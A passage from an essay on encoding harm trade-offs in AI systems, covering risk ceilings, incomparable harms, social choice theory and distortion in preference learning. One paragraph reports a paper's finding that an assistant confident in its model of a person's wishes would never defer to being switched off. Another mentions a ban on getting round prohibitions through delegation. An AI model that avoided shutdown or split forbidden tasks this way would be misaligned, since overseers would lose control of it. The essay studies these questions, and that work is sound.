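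Splitting a risk is a bigger problem in practice. A procedure with a 1 in 100,000 chance of death exceeds the limit. If the system divides it into twenty steps, each with a 1 in 2 million chance, every step passes, although the total risk is practically the same. This can happen without anyone trying to evade the rule. A dispatch service that accepts a 1 in a million risk of death on each of 5 million calls should expect to cause five deaths.

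The developer could set a ceiling on total risk instead, but would have to decide which period it covers and whether other copies of the system share it. With an annual limit, the system might use up its allowance preventing bruises in January and then be unable to send an ambulance for a broken leg in December.

Finite exchange rates don't have this problem. If a death is 10,000 times as bad as a broken limb, each 1 in 2 million risk of death counts as 0.005 of a broken limb. Twenty of them count as 0.1, the same as a single 1 in 100,000 risk, so dividing the procedure into steps doesn't change the total.

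A ceiling also weakens strict priority, since anyone who accepts a 1 in a million chance of death to avoid a certain broken limb has traded one harm against the other. A ceiling is probably best used as a safeguard on top of finite exchange rates. Every small risk would count through the exchange rates, and the ceiling would rule out large gambles that look worthwhile only because an exchange rate is badly wrong.

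### Firm boundaries on actions

Strict priority works better for rules about a system's actions than for probabilities of outcomes. Whether an agent pushes someone in front of a trolley is normally a yes-or-no question, and most plans don't involve pushing anyone. Those plans tie on the rule, so the system can compare their other effects. The same is true of obeying a shutdown instruction. But such a rule can forbid the least harmful act. In the trolley example, it forbids pushing the bystander, which kills one person, even though flipping the switch kills three.

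OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, combines boundaries of this kind with judgment. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that under the October 2026 version, minimizing harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company doesn't rely on instructions alone because models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address.

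The Spec also ranks instructions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that the Spec's red lines and basic chain of command are unchanged from the previous version. Rules at the top, or root, level come only from the Spec. Users can explicitly override user-level principles, and guidelines are weaker defaults that can give way even without an explicit instruction. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* similarly proposes that the system prompt, which a developer normally writes, should have lexical priority over users' prompts. Most requests don't conflict with any root-level rule, so the lower levels still matter.

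Moving a rule between levels changes who can waive it. The October version moved the principle of controlling and communicating side effects from root level to user level, which Mowshowitz regrets. It also added a note that the model shouldn't get around prohibitions through delegation or indirect action. The note makes it harder to split a forbidden task among several agents, but it doesn't limit the combined total of small risks that are each allowed.

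Within the boundaries, the model still has to weigh competing considerations. Mowshowitz observes that the Spec's five values (faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty, human agency and care) often conflict, so the document is necessarily about trade-offs. He contrasts its rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasizes character and virtue. He thinks the two documents have become more different. They differ in emphasis, since a document about character can also contain absolute prohibitions.

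When harm depends on what somebody else does, a firm boundary still needs a threshold for how likely misuse must be before the boundary applies. Almost any chemistry lesson has some small chance of helping a poisoner, and a model that had to avoid every such chance couldn't teach chemistry. With millions of users, though, even a very low probability per answer can add up to several poisonings.

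## Harms that people cannot rank

Exchange rates and strict priority settle every comparison between harms, but people sometimes can't say which of two harms is worse. A dispatcher might know exactly what plans P and R would do and still be unable to say whether one death is worse than a leak of ten thousand people's medical records. Anyone who finds the death obviously worse can imagine larger leaks until the answer is no longer obvious, unless they give death strict priority. Scalar utilities and full rankings are complete, so they can't leave such a pair unranked.

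### Incommensurable, incomparable or equally bad

Two values are incommensurable if no common unit measures both. Two options are incomparable if neither is better and they are not equally good. Options can be comparable even when they involve incommensurable values. Life and privacy may be incommensurable, yet nearly everyone would leak one phone number to save a life. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, gives the example of choosing between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, which have no obvious common unit but are easy to rank.

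Incomparability also differs from indifference, although the two are easy to confuse. A dispatcher choosing between two identical ambulances has no preference because they are equally good. If one had slightly better brakes, the dispatcher would choose it. But if plan R leaked 9,900 records instead of 10,000, the dispatcher might still be unable to rank it against the alternative.

### The small-improvement argument

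Call this milder plan R+. The argument that P and R are incomparable has four premises:

1. Neither P nor R is better than the other.
2. R+ is better than R.
3. R+ is not better than P.
4. If P and R were equally good, anything better than R would also be better than P.

If P and R were equally good, then R+ would be better than P by premises 2 and 4, which contradicts premise 3. So P and R are not equally good, and by premise 1 neither is better.

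Premise 4 follows from transitivity. Premise 2 is hard to reject, because R+ is the same leak with a hundred fewer victims. A serious objection therefore has to target premise 1 or 3.

A dispatcher might be unable to say whether a death is worse than a data leak of any size between 2,000 and 200,000 records, yet easily rank the leaks against each other. A full ranking cannot represent this. If larger leaks are always worse, it can treat only one size of leak as equally bad as the death. If that size is 10,000 records, a leak of 9,900 must rank as better than the death and a leak of 10,100 as worse.

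Wang's main example is a student of Jean-Paul Sartre who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. If he learned that he could help the war effort slightly more than he had thought, he would probably still not prefer either option.

### Ignorance, vagueness and parity

One reply is that the dispatcher doesn't know which plan is worse. Perhaps a death is exactly as bad as a leak of 14,000 records. In that case R and R+ are both better than P, and premises 1 and 3 are false. Wang answers that Sartre's student could know exactly what each choice would achieve and still find neither better. This rules out ignorance of the facts, but someone who knows them all might still not know how many leaked records are as bad as a death. Wang says that most philosophers working on the question think the difficulty lies in the values themselves, but doesn't argue against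 the minority who disagree.

Another reply is that "worse" is vague, as "bald" is. No exact number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else, and perhaps no exact number of records separates leaks that are less bad than a death from leaks that are worse. Each way of making "worse" precise gives a full ranking with its own cut-off, but our values don't determine which one to use. On this view, premise 1 isn't strictly true, because every precise version of "worse" ranks P and R.

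In *Human in the Loop!*, Ruth Chang objects to the reply that hard comparisons are merely vague, because we could settle a vague comparison by picking any precise meaning or by tossing a coin. Chang thinks the relation between the options in a hard choice never makes a coin toss acceptable, though there may be outside reasons for one, such as saving time. Wang thinks a coin toss would be wrong for Sartre's student but entirely appropriate for choosing between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, which can also be a hard choice. If Wang is right, our reluctance to toss a coin over a death may come from the stakes, and Chang's objection is weaker.

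Chang explains these cases by saying that the options are "on a par". Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in an Oxford student newspaper, reports her view that two lengths or weights must be equal or one must be greater, but that this isn't true of values. Parity is a fourth relation, alongside better, worse and equal. It holds between options that differ greatly in kind but are in the same neighborhood of value overall. Chang calls such options comparable and keeps "incomparable" for options outside the scope of rational choice. Options on a par are still incomparable in the sense used in the small-improvement argument.

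These explanations suggest different remedies. If developers don't know the right exchange rate, they can try to find out more, and meanwhile average over the rates they think likely. If "worse" is vague, they can choose a rate within the range the vagueness leaves open. If P and R are on a par, there is no rate to discover, and Chang would consider it a mistake to choose one arbitrarily.

### What forced choices hide

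Suppose judges who must choose split evenly between P and R, and between P and R+, but prefer R+ to R 99% of the time. The log-odds around this cycle sum to 4.6 instead of zero, so no set of Bradley–Terry scores fits exactly. With 100 comparisons of each pair, the best fit puts the death (P) midway between the two leaks, 0.74 below R+ and 0.74 above R. It predicts that judges will choose R+ over P 68% of the time, and P over R 68% of the time, although they split evenly on both. The fitted scores therefore rank the leak as worse than a death, but as better than a death if it spares a hundred of the ten thousand people.

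If nobody compares R+ with P or R, the problem is invisible because P and R get equal scores, as if the judges were indifferent. Wang makes a similar point about someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona. We can't tell from the choice alone whether they preferred Lisbon all along, picked it arbitrarily, or thought about the choice until they formed a preference.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* describes one way that people might answer when they have to. A person has two utilities, perhaps one for physical safety and one for privacy. If one option is better on both, they choose it. If the utilities conflict, they compare weighted averages, but the weight varies slightly from one question to the next. Let t be the average weight on the first utility, and let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the advantages of option x over option y on the two utilities.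 If the weight varies little, the chance of choosing x is approximately

P(x over y) = Φ((tΔ₁ + (1 − t)Δ₂) / (τ|Δ₁ − Δ₂|))

where τ is the standard deviation of the weight. Take t = 0.5 and τ = 0.05. If x's advantages are 0.6 and 0.4, they average 0.5 and the person chooses x practically every time. If they are 10 and −9, they also average 0.5, but the person chooses x only 70% of the time. A learner that assumes a single utility will see someone who makes mistakes, even though both utilities are perfectly stable.

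Allowing for incomparable options can affect whether an AI assistant submits to human control. In the paper's model, the assistant can carry out a plan, do nothing, or defer to a person who can switch it off. If the assistant is certain of what the person wants and the person's choices look noisy, deferring is never the best action, because the person might stop a good plan by mistake. The paper proves that letting people call options incomparable removes this problem for a rational person, because no other action is then better than deferring under all the utility functions at once.

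The result depends on the weight varying at random. Someone who always resolved the conflict the same way, perhaps out of habit, would look completely consistent, and the learner would have no sign of the conflict.

### Several priorities in one person

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, represent conflict by counting the support for each side separately. In their model, a person has several priorities, each with a weight. For a trolley problem, these might be saving as many people as possible, saving family members, and not letting harm fall disproportionately on certain groups. In a choice between two options, the weighted support for the first adds up to s⁺ and the weighted support for the second to s⁻. There are three kinds of result:

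- If s⁺ + s⁻ is below a threshold, the person is indifferent.
- If the total is high enough but the difference between s⁺ and s⁻ is small relative to it, the person is conflicted.
- Otherwise, the person prefers the option with more support.

Someone who is indifferent about whether a trolley hits a plastic bag or an old sandwich may be conflicted when the choice is between their mother and 1,000 strangers.

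Suppose total support below 0.25 means indifference, and above that a preference requires a difference of at least a quarter of the total. Support of 0.04 against 0.02 then means indifference, and support of 0.40 against 0.38 means conflict. A scalar utility keeps only the difference, which is 0.02 in both cases, so it represents the conflict as a near-tie.

Flanigan and Si prove that standard score models, including Bradley–Terry and Thurstone's model with equal noise, are a special case of their model in which both thresholds are zero and every priority is separable. When both thresholds are zero, people are never undecided. A priority is separable if its support for an option in one situation doesn't depend on what the system does in others.

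Many ideas of fairness are not separable. Suppose a spare ambulance can cover either the North or the South district on each of two nights. A resident gives a weight of 0.9 to each district getting a night and 0.1 to covering their family in the North. The resident is asked about each night separately. For Monday, the first priority favors the South if the North has Tuesday, and the North if the South has Tuesday. These possibilities cancel out, so the resident chooses the North, where their family lives. The same happens for Tuesday, so the South gets neither night.

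A learner that assumes separable priorities will infer that the resident cares only about family and send the ambulance North on both nights. With each priority scored from 0 to 1, this plan is worth 0.1 to the resident, while one night in each district is worth 0.95. Flanigan and Si prove that when a priority cancels out exactly like this, no algorithm can recover its weight from comparisons within single situations, however many there are.

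A learner can also misread a priority that doesn't cancel exactly. Suppose the resident cares only about proportionality, and wants the North to have 55% of the cover and the South 45%. Leaving the North with nothing is then slightly worse than leaving the South with nothing, so the resident favors the North each night. The learner again gives the North everything, though an even split would be much closer to what the resident wants. Here a learner that knew about the priority might interpret the answers correctly.

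Asking people to compare larger options would help in both cases, as it did for the developer choosing between language models. "North on both nights, or one night each?" is still a pairwise comparison, and the answer provides information that the separate questions miss. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to describe their priorities in words, then using the comparisons to estimate the weights. They haven't tested this, and someone would still have to turn the descriptions into mathematics.

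### Letting people say they can't decide

People show signs of indecision when they have to choose. Flanigan and Si examined 20 interviews from an earlier study, in which each participant talked through three decisions about who should get a kidney. They found signs such as hedging and going back and forth in 18 of the interviews. One participant, who had to choose between ten more years of life for someone with a dependent and twenty for someone without, said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

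Flanigan and Si tested how much forced answers matter by simulating people with five priorities who chose between candidates for a scarce resource. When undecided, they tossed a coin, followed their most important priority, or chose the candidate most like themselves. A learner that assumed the Bradley–Terry model got the weights wrong by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. Decisions based on these weights were usually good, losing 0.5% to 2.6% of the available value on average, but they lost 17% to 39% in the worst cases.

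In a second set of simulations, people could report that they were undecided. With a moderate amount of indecision, a learner that used these reports reduced its error in the weights to below 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 2, after about 25 questions. After 100 questions, its error was 0.014, compared with 0.16 for a learner that relied on forced choices and 0.34 for one that discarded the undecided answers. The forced-choice learner had the larger error even though its simulated people followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

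Undecided answers help because they narrow the range of possible weights more than a stated preference does. An undecided answer implies that the two sides are nearly balanced, while a preference implies only that one side has more support, by any amount. Forced choices did better only at the highest level of indecision, where most answers were undecided.

These simulated people reported their indecision accurately, apart from some random noise. Real people might avoid the effort of thinking by saying they can't decide. The learner also picked the most informative question each time, so the advantage could be smaller with a fixed questionnaire.

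Letting people distinguish conflict from indifference, rather than only say that they were undecided, made almost no difference. A single "can't decide" button may therefore be enough for estimating weights. But once a learner has precise weights, it can add up the support and rank every pair, including the pairs that people declined to rank. Flanigan and Si use this total to measure errors and explicitly avoid calling it the person's preference. To preserve people's indecision, a system has to keep the thresholds as well as the weights.

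### Why optimizers miss hard choices

Wang argues that AI agents designed as optimizers can't recognize incomparable options. Developers usually give an agent several objectives in one of two ways. They can combine the objectives in a weighted sum, which gives every option a number and so makes all options comparable. Or they can use Pareto optimization, which removes an option only if another is at least as good on every objective and better on one.

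Pareto optimization would keep both P and R, but it would also keep both options in a choice between a death and the leak of one phone number, and it can keep options that are equally good. An agent therefore can't tell from the remaining options whether the choice is hard. Choosing at random doesn't show that the choice is hard either, because an agent that gives each option a 50% chance may just be uncertain or may find the options equally good.

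Wang describes a study of liver allocation in which Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of policies and compared total deaths, regional differences in access and transport distances. They identified the policies that no other policy beat on every measure, and left the choice among them to policymakers. The chosen policy then automatically ranks all patients, including pairs that a doctor might find impossible to rank.

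Wang's argument applies to a single optimizer, and Wang suggests combining several. The idea comes from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who hold that two options are incomparable when it is permissible to prefer either one. An agent could contain many scoring models, each with slightly different but permissible weights. If the same option scores highest in every model, the agent prefers it. Otherwise, the agent treats the choice as hard.

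In the dispatch example, the number of leaked records treated as equivalent to one death might range from 2,000 to 200,000 across the models. The models would differ in how they rank P against R and P against R+, but they would all rank R+ above R, so the agent passes the small-improvement test. Each model is an ordinary scalar utility, and the partial ranking contains only the comparisons that are the same in every model.

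Wang hasn't tested the idea and expects it to be slower and more expensive than using one model. Developers would also have to choose the range, and each end would be as sharp a cutoff as any single exchange rate. If the range began at 2,000 records, a leak of 1,999 would be definitely better than a death, but two more records would make it a hard choice.

### Handing hard choices to people

Chang wants machines to recognize hard choices so that people can settle them. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a project Chang leads to build such systems. In hiring, for example, the system would flag two candidates who are on a par, and the hiring committee would decide which values matter most for the job. That decision would also change how the system ranks later candidates. If the candidates really are on a par, the committee has to commit to a value rather than uncover an answer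 the system missed.

The project was planned to last one year and uses simplified "toy" models, so it can't show much about how well the approach would work in a hospital or a dispatch center. Wang points out that handing every hard choice to a person would defeat the purpose of a self-driving car and could be very dangerous. An emergency dispatcher has only slightly more time to decide than a person in the car. A committee could discuss typical conflicts in advance, but the system would then apply the committee's decisions to cases it never considered.

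### Acting without a ranking

Eckersley (2019) argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have ordinary utility functions. The argument starts from theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about comparing whole populations. Each theorem shows that several principles most people find compelling together rank some populations in a circle. Eckersley warns that learning from human choices doesn't avoid the problem, because human supervisors' comparisons reflect the same conflicting principles.

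The proposed solution is to leave some of the comparisons open. Eckersley proves that leaving just one open is never enough to break a circle. The dispatcher, for example, prefers Q to P, R to Q and P to R. If the dispatcher leaves only the comparison between P and R open, the other two still imply that R is better than P. Leaving both comparisons with R open does break the circle, and the dispatcher can still rank Q above P.

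Eckersley also considers giving each comparison a probability, such as a 70% chance that A is better than B. This suits someone who thinks there is a right answer that we don't know. It fits parity poorly, because neither of two options on a par is better than the other.

The main drawback of a partial ranking is that it may not determine which option to choose when the system has to act. Eckersley lists several possible responses and concedes that none is ideal. The system could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, look for an option that is clearly better, treat the unranked options as equally good, or do research to break the tie. For the dispatch system, doing nothing means sending nobody, which may be worse than either plan. Looking for a better plan is more promising, if there is time.

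*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* discusses two rules for narrowing the options. One removes an option only if another beats it on every utility. The other keeps only options that are best on at least one utility. Suppose plan A scores 10 for physical safety and 0 for privacy, plan B scores 0 and 10, and plan C scores 6 on both. The first rule keeps all three plans, but the second rejects plan C, even though it has the highest average score. Developers could avoid this by adding weighted averages to the list of utilities, but the system would still have to choose among the remaining plans.

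Treating those plans as equally good can cause trouble over a series of choices. A system that has chosen R+ might switch to P, because neither is better, and then from P to R for the same reason. It has then exposed a hundred more people's records than R+ would have, with no benefit in return. To prevent this, the system can record the plans it has given up and refuse to switch to anything worse than one of them.

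A fixed default is more predictable than a coin toss. The city could, for example, have the system prevent the death whenever the ranking gives no answer. But this brings back a precise exchange rate, because the system would then accept a leak of up to 200,000 records to save one life. The city can still log which decisions depended on the default so that people can review them later.

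## Comparing harms to different people

Most choices between harms also decide who suffers them. A broken wrist may mean a few uncomfortable weeks for an office worker and a season without pay for a roofer. A system that only records how one judge thinks harms should be distributed needs no comparisons between people beyond those the judge makes. If it has to combine the welfare of everyone affected, it needs some interpersonal comparability, either of welfare levels (who is worse off) or of changes in welfare (who loses more).

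### Learning one judge's rule

Suppose a dispatcher says it would be worse for Ines to lose a hand than for Ruth to lose a foot. The dispatcher has already compared the two women's losses, so the system can store the judgment like any other pairwise comparison between complete outcomes.

A system can also try to learn the rule behind such answers. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, start with a number for each person's welfare under each option. If one option gives two people 3 and 0 and another gives them 1 and 1, a judge who adds welfare up prefers the first, while a judge who looks only at the worst-off person prefers the second. Pardeshi and colleagues assume that the judge ranks options by a power mean:

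M(u) = (Σ wᵢ uᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

where uᵢ is person i's welfare and the weights wᵢ sum to 1. With p = 1 this is a weighted average. Lower values of p favor people who are worse off, and in the limit of minus infinity only the worst-off person counts. If the weights are known, the number of comparisons needed to learn p grows only with the logarithm of the number of people. If the weights are unknown, it grows slightly faster than the number of people.

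The method takes everyone's welfare numbers as given, but the judge's choice is evidence about p only if the 3 and the 1 are on a common scale across people. Berdoz and Wattenhofer use the same family of formulas to define what an AI policymaker should maximize. They ask people to report utilities within fixed limits, but note that this doesn't make the utilities comparable. If everyone's worst outcome gets the lowest number, one person's bruise may get the same number as another's death.

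### Arrow's theorem

Suppose the system has only each person's own ranking and can't compare one person's position with another's. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with at least two people and three options, no rule for combining such rankings meets all of these conditions:

- It produces a complete and transitive overall ranking for every possible combination of individual rankings.
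- If everyone ranks x above y, the overall ranking does too.
- The overall ranking of x and y depends only on how people rank those two options.
- Nobody is a dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences always prevail.

Majority voting fails the first condition. Suppose three residents are choosing a site for an ambulance station. One ranks the sites, from best to worst, North, South, East; another South, East, North; and the third East, North, South. Two of the three prefer North to South, two prefer South to East, and two prefer East to North, so the majority's preferences form a cycle even though each resident's ranking is transitive.

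The most influential explanation of Arrow's impossibility theorem, from Amartya Sen, is that individual rankings contain too little information. Lotteries can give each person an interval scale, but this doesn't help on its own because each scale has its own zero and unit. Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, recounts how the impossibility returns whenever a rule must ignore these differences in scale and can't compare people.

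*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) notes that the conditions of Arrow's theorem don't carry over directly to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which fits continuous scores to probabilities of choice. The paper uses the theorem only to motivate the view that no way of combining conflicting preferences is neutral. That view seems right, since a developer who pools people's comparisons has chosen a rule for combining them.

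### Comparing levels and comparing changes

If the system can tell who is worse off than whom, it can use leximin. This rule chooses the plan whose worst-off person is better off. If there is a tie, it compares the second-worst-off people, and so on. To add up welfare instead, the system must compare the sizes of people's gains and losses.

Suppose one crew can treat either Ines or Ruth, while Omar is unaffected. Plan S sends the crew to Ines, and plan T sends it to Ruth. The first row of the table gives the resulting welfare of Ines, Omar and Ruth, in that order. The other rows have different numbers but keep each person's ranking of the plans the same.

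| Change to the numbers | Plan S | Plan T | Higher sum | Leximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 9, 9 | 0, 9, 16 | T, 25 to 22 | S |
| Square root of every number | 2, 3, 3 | 0, 3, 4 | S, 8 to 7 | S |
| 20 added to Ines's numbers | 24, 9, 9 | 20, 9, 16 | T, 45 to 42 | T |
| Ines's numbers multiplied by 10 | 40, 9, 9 | 0, 9, 16 | S, 58 to 25 | S |

Plan T has the higher sum because Ruth's step from 9 to 16 is larger than Ines's step from 0 to 4. An order-preserving change, such as taking square roots, reverses the ranking by sum if it makes Ruth's step smaller than Ines's. Applying the same order-preserving change to everyone never affects the leximin ranking, because 4 stays above 0.

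If 20 is added to Ines's numbers alone, the sum still favors T by 3 because nobody's gain or loss has changed, but leximin switches to T because Ines no longer looks badly off. Multiplying Ines's numbers by 10 changes her unit and reverses the sum's ranking. Leximin therefore needs levels that can be compared between people but no unit, while the sum needs a common unit but not a common zero.

The square roots can also express a moral view. A judge who accepts the original numbers as real amounts of welfare but uses a power mean with p = 1/2 will also choose S. We can't tell from the choice alone whether a judge thinks Ruth's gain is smaller than in the original numbers or thinks gains to worse-off people matter more.

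### Relabeling welfare or changing it

In 1977 Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers showed that an ordinal scale seems to leave little choice of rule. They required a rule to rank one plan above another if it is better for someone and worse for nobody, to ignore who is at which level, and to ignore people who fare the same under both plans. They also required the rule's verdict to stay the same if everyone's numbers undergo the same order-preserving change. Only two kinds of rule meet all these requirements, leximin and its opposite, leximax, which gives absolute priority to the best-off person affected.

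This looks like a serious problem for ordinal representations. Leximax is hard to defend, and under leximin no benefit to Ruth, however large, could justify even the slightest loss to Ines if Ines would then be the worst off.

Nebel rejects the last requirement. The numbers can change because we have relabeled the same levels of welfare or because people's welfare has changed. Relabeling shouldn't affect what we ought to do, but a change in welfare might. Sen had noticed a similar ambiguity in doubling everyone's utility, which could mean that everyone is better off or that the unit has been halved.

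Nebel's counterexample is a rule called Headcount-then-Leximin. It sets a welfare threshold, chooses the plan with more people above it, and breaks ties by leximin. Suppose the threshold is the level labeled 10. Plan T lifts Ruth above it and plan S lifts nobody, so the rule chooses T. If we relabel every level with its square root, the threshold becomes about 3.2 and Ruth is still above it at 4, so the rule still chooses T. But if people's real welfare fell to the levels originally labeled 2, 3 and 3 under S and 0, 3 and 4 under T, nobody would reach the threshold and leximin would choose S.

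The rule depends only on who is above or below a level, so it requires only an ordinal scale. Nebel compares it to a rock collector who wants only rocks above a certain hardness. A similar rule gives each person a separate threshold. It avoids Arrow's dictator without comparing people at all, although it uses a fixed order of people to break ties.

Nebel grants that, other things being equal, a theory that meets the invariance requirement is preferable. The requirement therefore counts in favor of leximin, but it does not follow from having only an ordinal scale. A dispatch service could use a threshold such as permanent disability, but someone would have to defend the choice of level, since the ranking provides no reason for one. Counting people above a threshold also has the drawback of ignoring losses to anyone already below it, which is why the rule lets Ines fall from 4 to 0 in the example.

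### What pooled comparisons leave out

Developers pool many people's pairwise comparisons and rarely ask for anyone's level of welfare, so a majority with little at stake can outvote a minority with a lot at stake. Suppose a new policy would raise the welfare of sixty people by 1 each and lower the welfare of forty others by 10 each. The total change is 60 − 400 = −340. If everyone reliably chooses what is better for them, 60% of the comparisons favor the policy, and its score in a Bradley–Terry model is 0.4 above the status quo. The comparisons would be the same if the forty people lost only 0.1 each, although the total change would then be +56.

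*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on users' comparisons teaches the chatbot to leave the grants out, which helps most users slightly and badly hurts those who need the money. The paper proves that no deterministic method can always rank options by average utility from comparisons like these, even with unlimited data.

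Fitted Bradley–Terry scores rank options by Borda count. An option's Borda score is the chance that a random person prefers it to a randomly drawn rival. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) proves this result. At the best fit, each option's predicted win rate equals its actual win rate. Raising an option's score raises its predicted chance of beating every rival, so options that actually win more often must have higher scores.

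The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every option. A neural network computes the scores of different responses from shared parameters, which can cause further errors. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem that when every annotator prefers one response to another, even a simple linear reward model can give the preferred response the lower score.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) shows how Borda can overrule a majority. Two people rank red first, green second and blue last. Three people rank blue first, red second and green last. Borda scores each colour by its wins across everyone's pairwise comparisons, which gives red 7, blue 6 and green 2. Red wins although three of the five people rank blue first. Without green, blue would beat red by 3 to 2. Borda therefore violates Arrow's condition that the order of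 red and blue should depend only on how each person ranks those two.

It isn't clear that red is the wrong choice. Suppose everyone values their favorite at 1 and their last choice at 0. If the three people who prefer blue value red at 0.9, red totals 4.7 and blue totals 3. If they value red at only 0.1, red totals 2.3 and blue is better. The rankings are the same in both cases.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda scores rank options in the same order as average utility if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same, reasonably regular distribution for every option. That assumption is plausible when people disagree in much the same way about every option, but not when one policy imposes a large loss on a particular group.

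### How much average welfare can be lost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much average utility a method can lose. Its measure, called distortion, is the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility of the option or model that the method selects. A method with a distortion of 5 can end up with only a fifth of the best possible average.

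Everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1. Each person's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model in which the score gap is the utility gap multiplied by β, so a person with a higher β more reliably chooses the option with higher utility. With β = 10, a person chooses an option worth 0.1 over one worth 0 about 73% of the time, and almost always chooses an option worth 1 over one worth 0.

Noise therefore helps, because people with more at stake answer more consistently. In the example of the sixty and the forty, dividing the welfare changes by 10 to fit the scale gives a gain of 0.1 and a loss of 1. If β = 10, only 44% of the answers favor the policy, so it correctly loses when the comparisons are pooled. If β = 30, 57% favor it and it wins. Average utility is then 0.06 when it could have been 0.40, a ratio of 6.7.

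Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person answers only one question, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

when there are many options. This is 1.08 for β = 1 and 5 for β = 10. To see why, take β = 10 and suppose that 4.8% of people value one special option at 1 and all the others at 0. Everybody else values the special option at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. The small group almost always chooses the special option over any other, while the large group leans only slightly against it. The two effects cancel, so every pair of options splits 50–50. The special option has about five times the average utility of the others, but nothing in the pooled answers shows which option it is.

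Gölz and colleagues proved an upper limit on Borda's distortion equal to the square of this expression, or 25 for β = 10. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) lowered this limit to twice the expression, or 10. For large β, this is nearly the best possible limit, because Borda's distortion comes close to β in some cases.

The result is worse when developers keep the trained model close to the original, as they usually do. The fitted scores are then least accurate for pairs that people rarely compared, and the model may have only such options to choose from. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion of standard reinforcement learning from human feedback can grow exponentially with β in this setting.

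These bounds depend on strong assumptions about comparisons between people. A common β means that everyone's answers are equally sensitive to a given amount of welfare, but people in the experiment with tilted bars differed sixfold in their sensitivity to the same gap. If the forty losers in the example answered with β = 1 and the other sixty people with β = 10, support for the policy would rise from 44% to 55% without any change in welfare, because the losers' less consistent answers would count for less.

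Distortion also depends on where zero is on the welfare scale. If everyone in the 50–50 example were 0.5 better off under every option, their choices would stay the same, but the ratio between the best option and the others would fall from 5 to about 1.07. For harms, the absolute loss in welfare is probably more informative than the ratio.

### Voting rules and game equilibria

A maximal lottery is an alternative to a fitted score that assigns a probability to each option. If two players each choose an option and a random person picks the one they prefer, no opponent can beat a player who draws from the maximal lottery on average. For the three ambulance sites, the lottery gives each site a probability of one third. Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to language models by training a model against opponents generated from its earlier versions.

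If one option beats every other by a majority, a maximal lottery always selects it, so blue wins in the example with five people. Adding an exact copy of an option doesn't change the lottery's outcome, but Borda scores can change when a training set contains many paraphrases of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues caution that near-copies can still affect a maximal lottery.

Nash learning also achieves the lowest distortion that Gölz and colleagues prove possible with one comparison per person. This guarantee still holds when the trained model must stay close to the original model. For β = 10, its distortion is 5, half of Alipour and Goyal's limit for Borda.

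But respecting majorities doesn't protect a minority with more at stake. When people answer reliably, the maximal lottery puts all its probability on a policy that benefits sixty people by 1 each and harms forty people by 10 each. Borda and Nash learning pick the same winner when there are only two options. The guarantee also weakens as β rises, and it disappears if people always choose the option they prefer.

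Alipour and Goyal also study Copeland's rule, which counts how many rivals an option beats by a majority. Developers effectively use this rule when they replace each set of votes with the majority's choice before fitting scores. Its worst-case loss has the same limit as Borda's, even though it doesn't use the size of each majority. Selecting a random person's favorite does much worse, because the possible loss grows with the number of options.

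People who understand the rule can try to manipulate it. In the color example, the three people who prefer blue could falsely rank red last. Blue would then come first with 6 wins, ahead of green with 5 and red with 4. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that contributors to training data could do the same through their labels and their choice of comparisons. It also predicts that averaging will smooth away rare but important preferences.

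Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train a model that can respond differently to different groups of users, including overlapping ones, instead of giving everyone the same compromise. Each group gets the same worst-case guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population, and the result is nearly optimal if the members of a group share a favorite response. In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees and one simulated comparison per person, the average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, against 1.28 for Nash learning.

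Personalization works for coffee because one person's cup doesn't determine anyone else's. But a city can't put its only ambulance station in three places, and a system that sends the crew to Ruth can't also send it to Ines. Personalization can reduce conflicts over what a chatbot says to each user, but it can't settle who should bear an unavoidable harm.

Siththaranjan and colleagues instead estimate a distribution of scores for each response, which can show where people or goals conflict. They tested this on data that mixed judgments of helpfulness with judgments of harmlessness. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful response for 25% of prompts designed to get around safeguards. Ranking responses by a very low quantile of the estimated distribution reduced this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. Choosing by a low quantile resembles favoring the worst-off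 person, but it can let a few people with extreme views veto a response.

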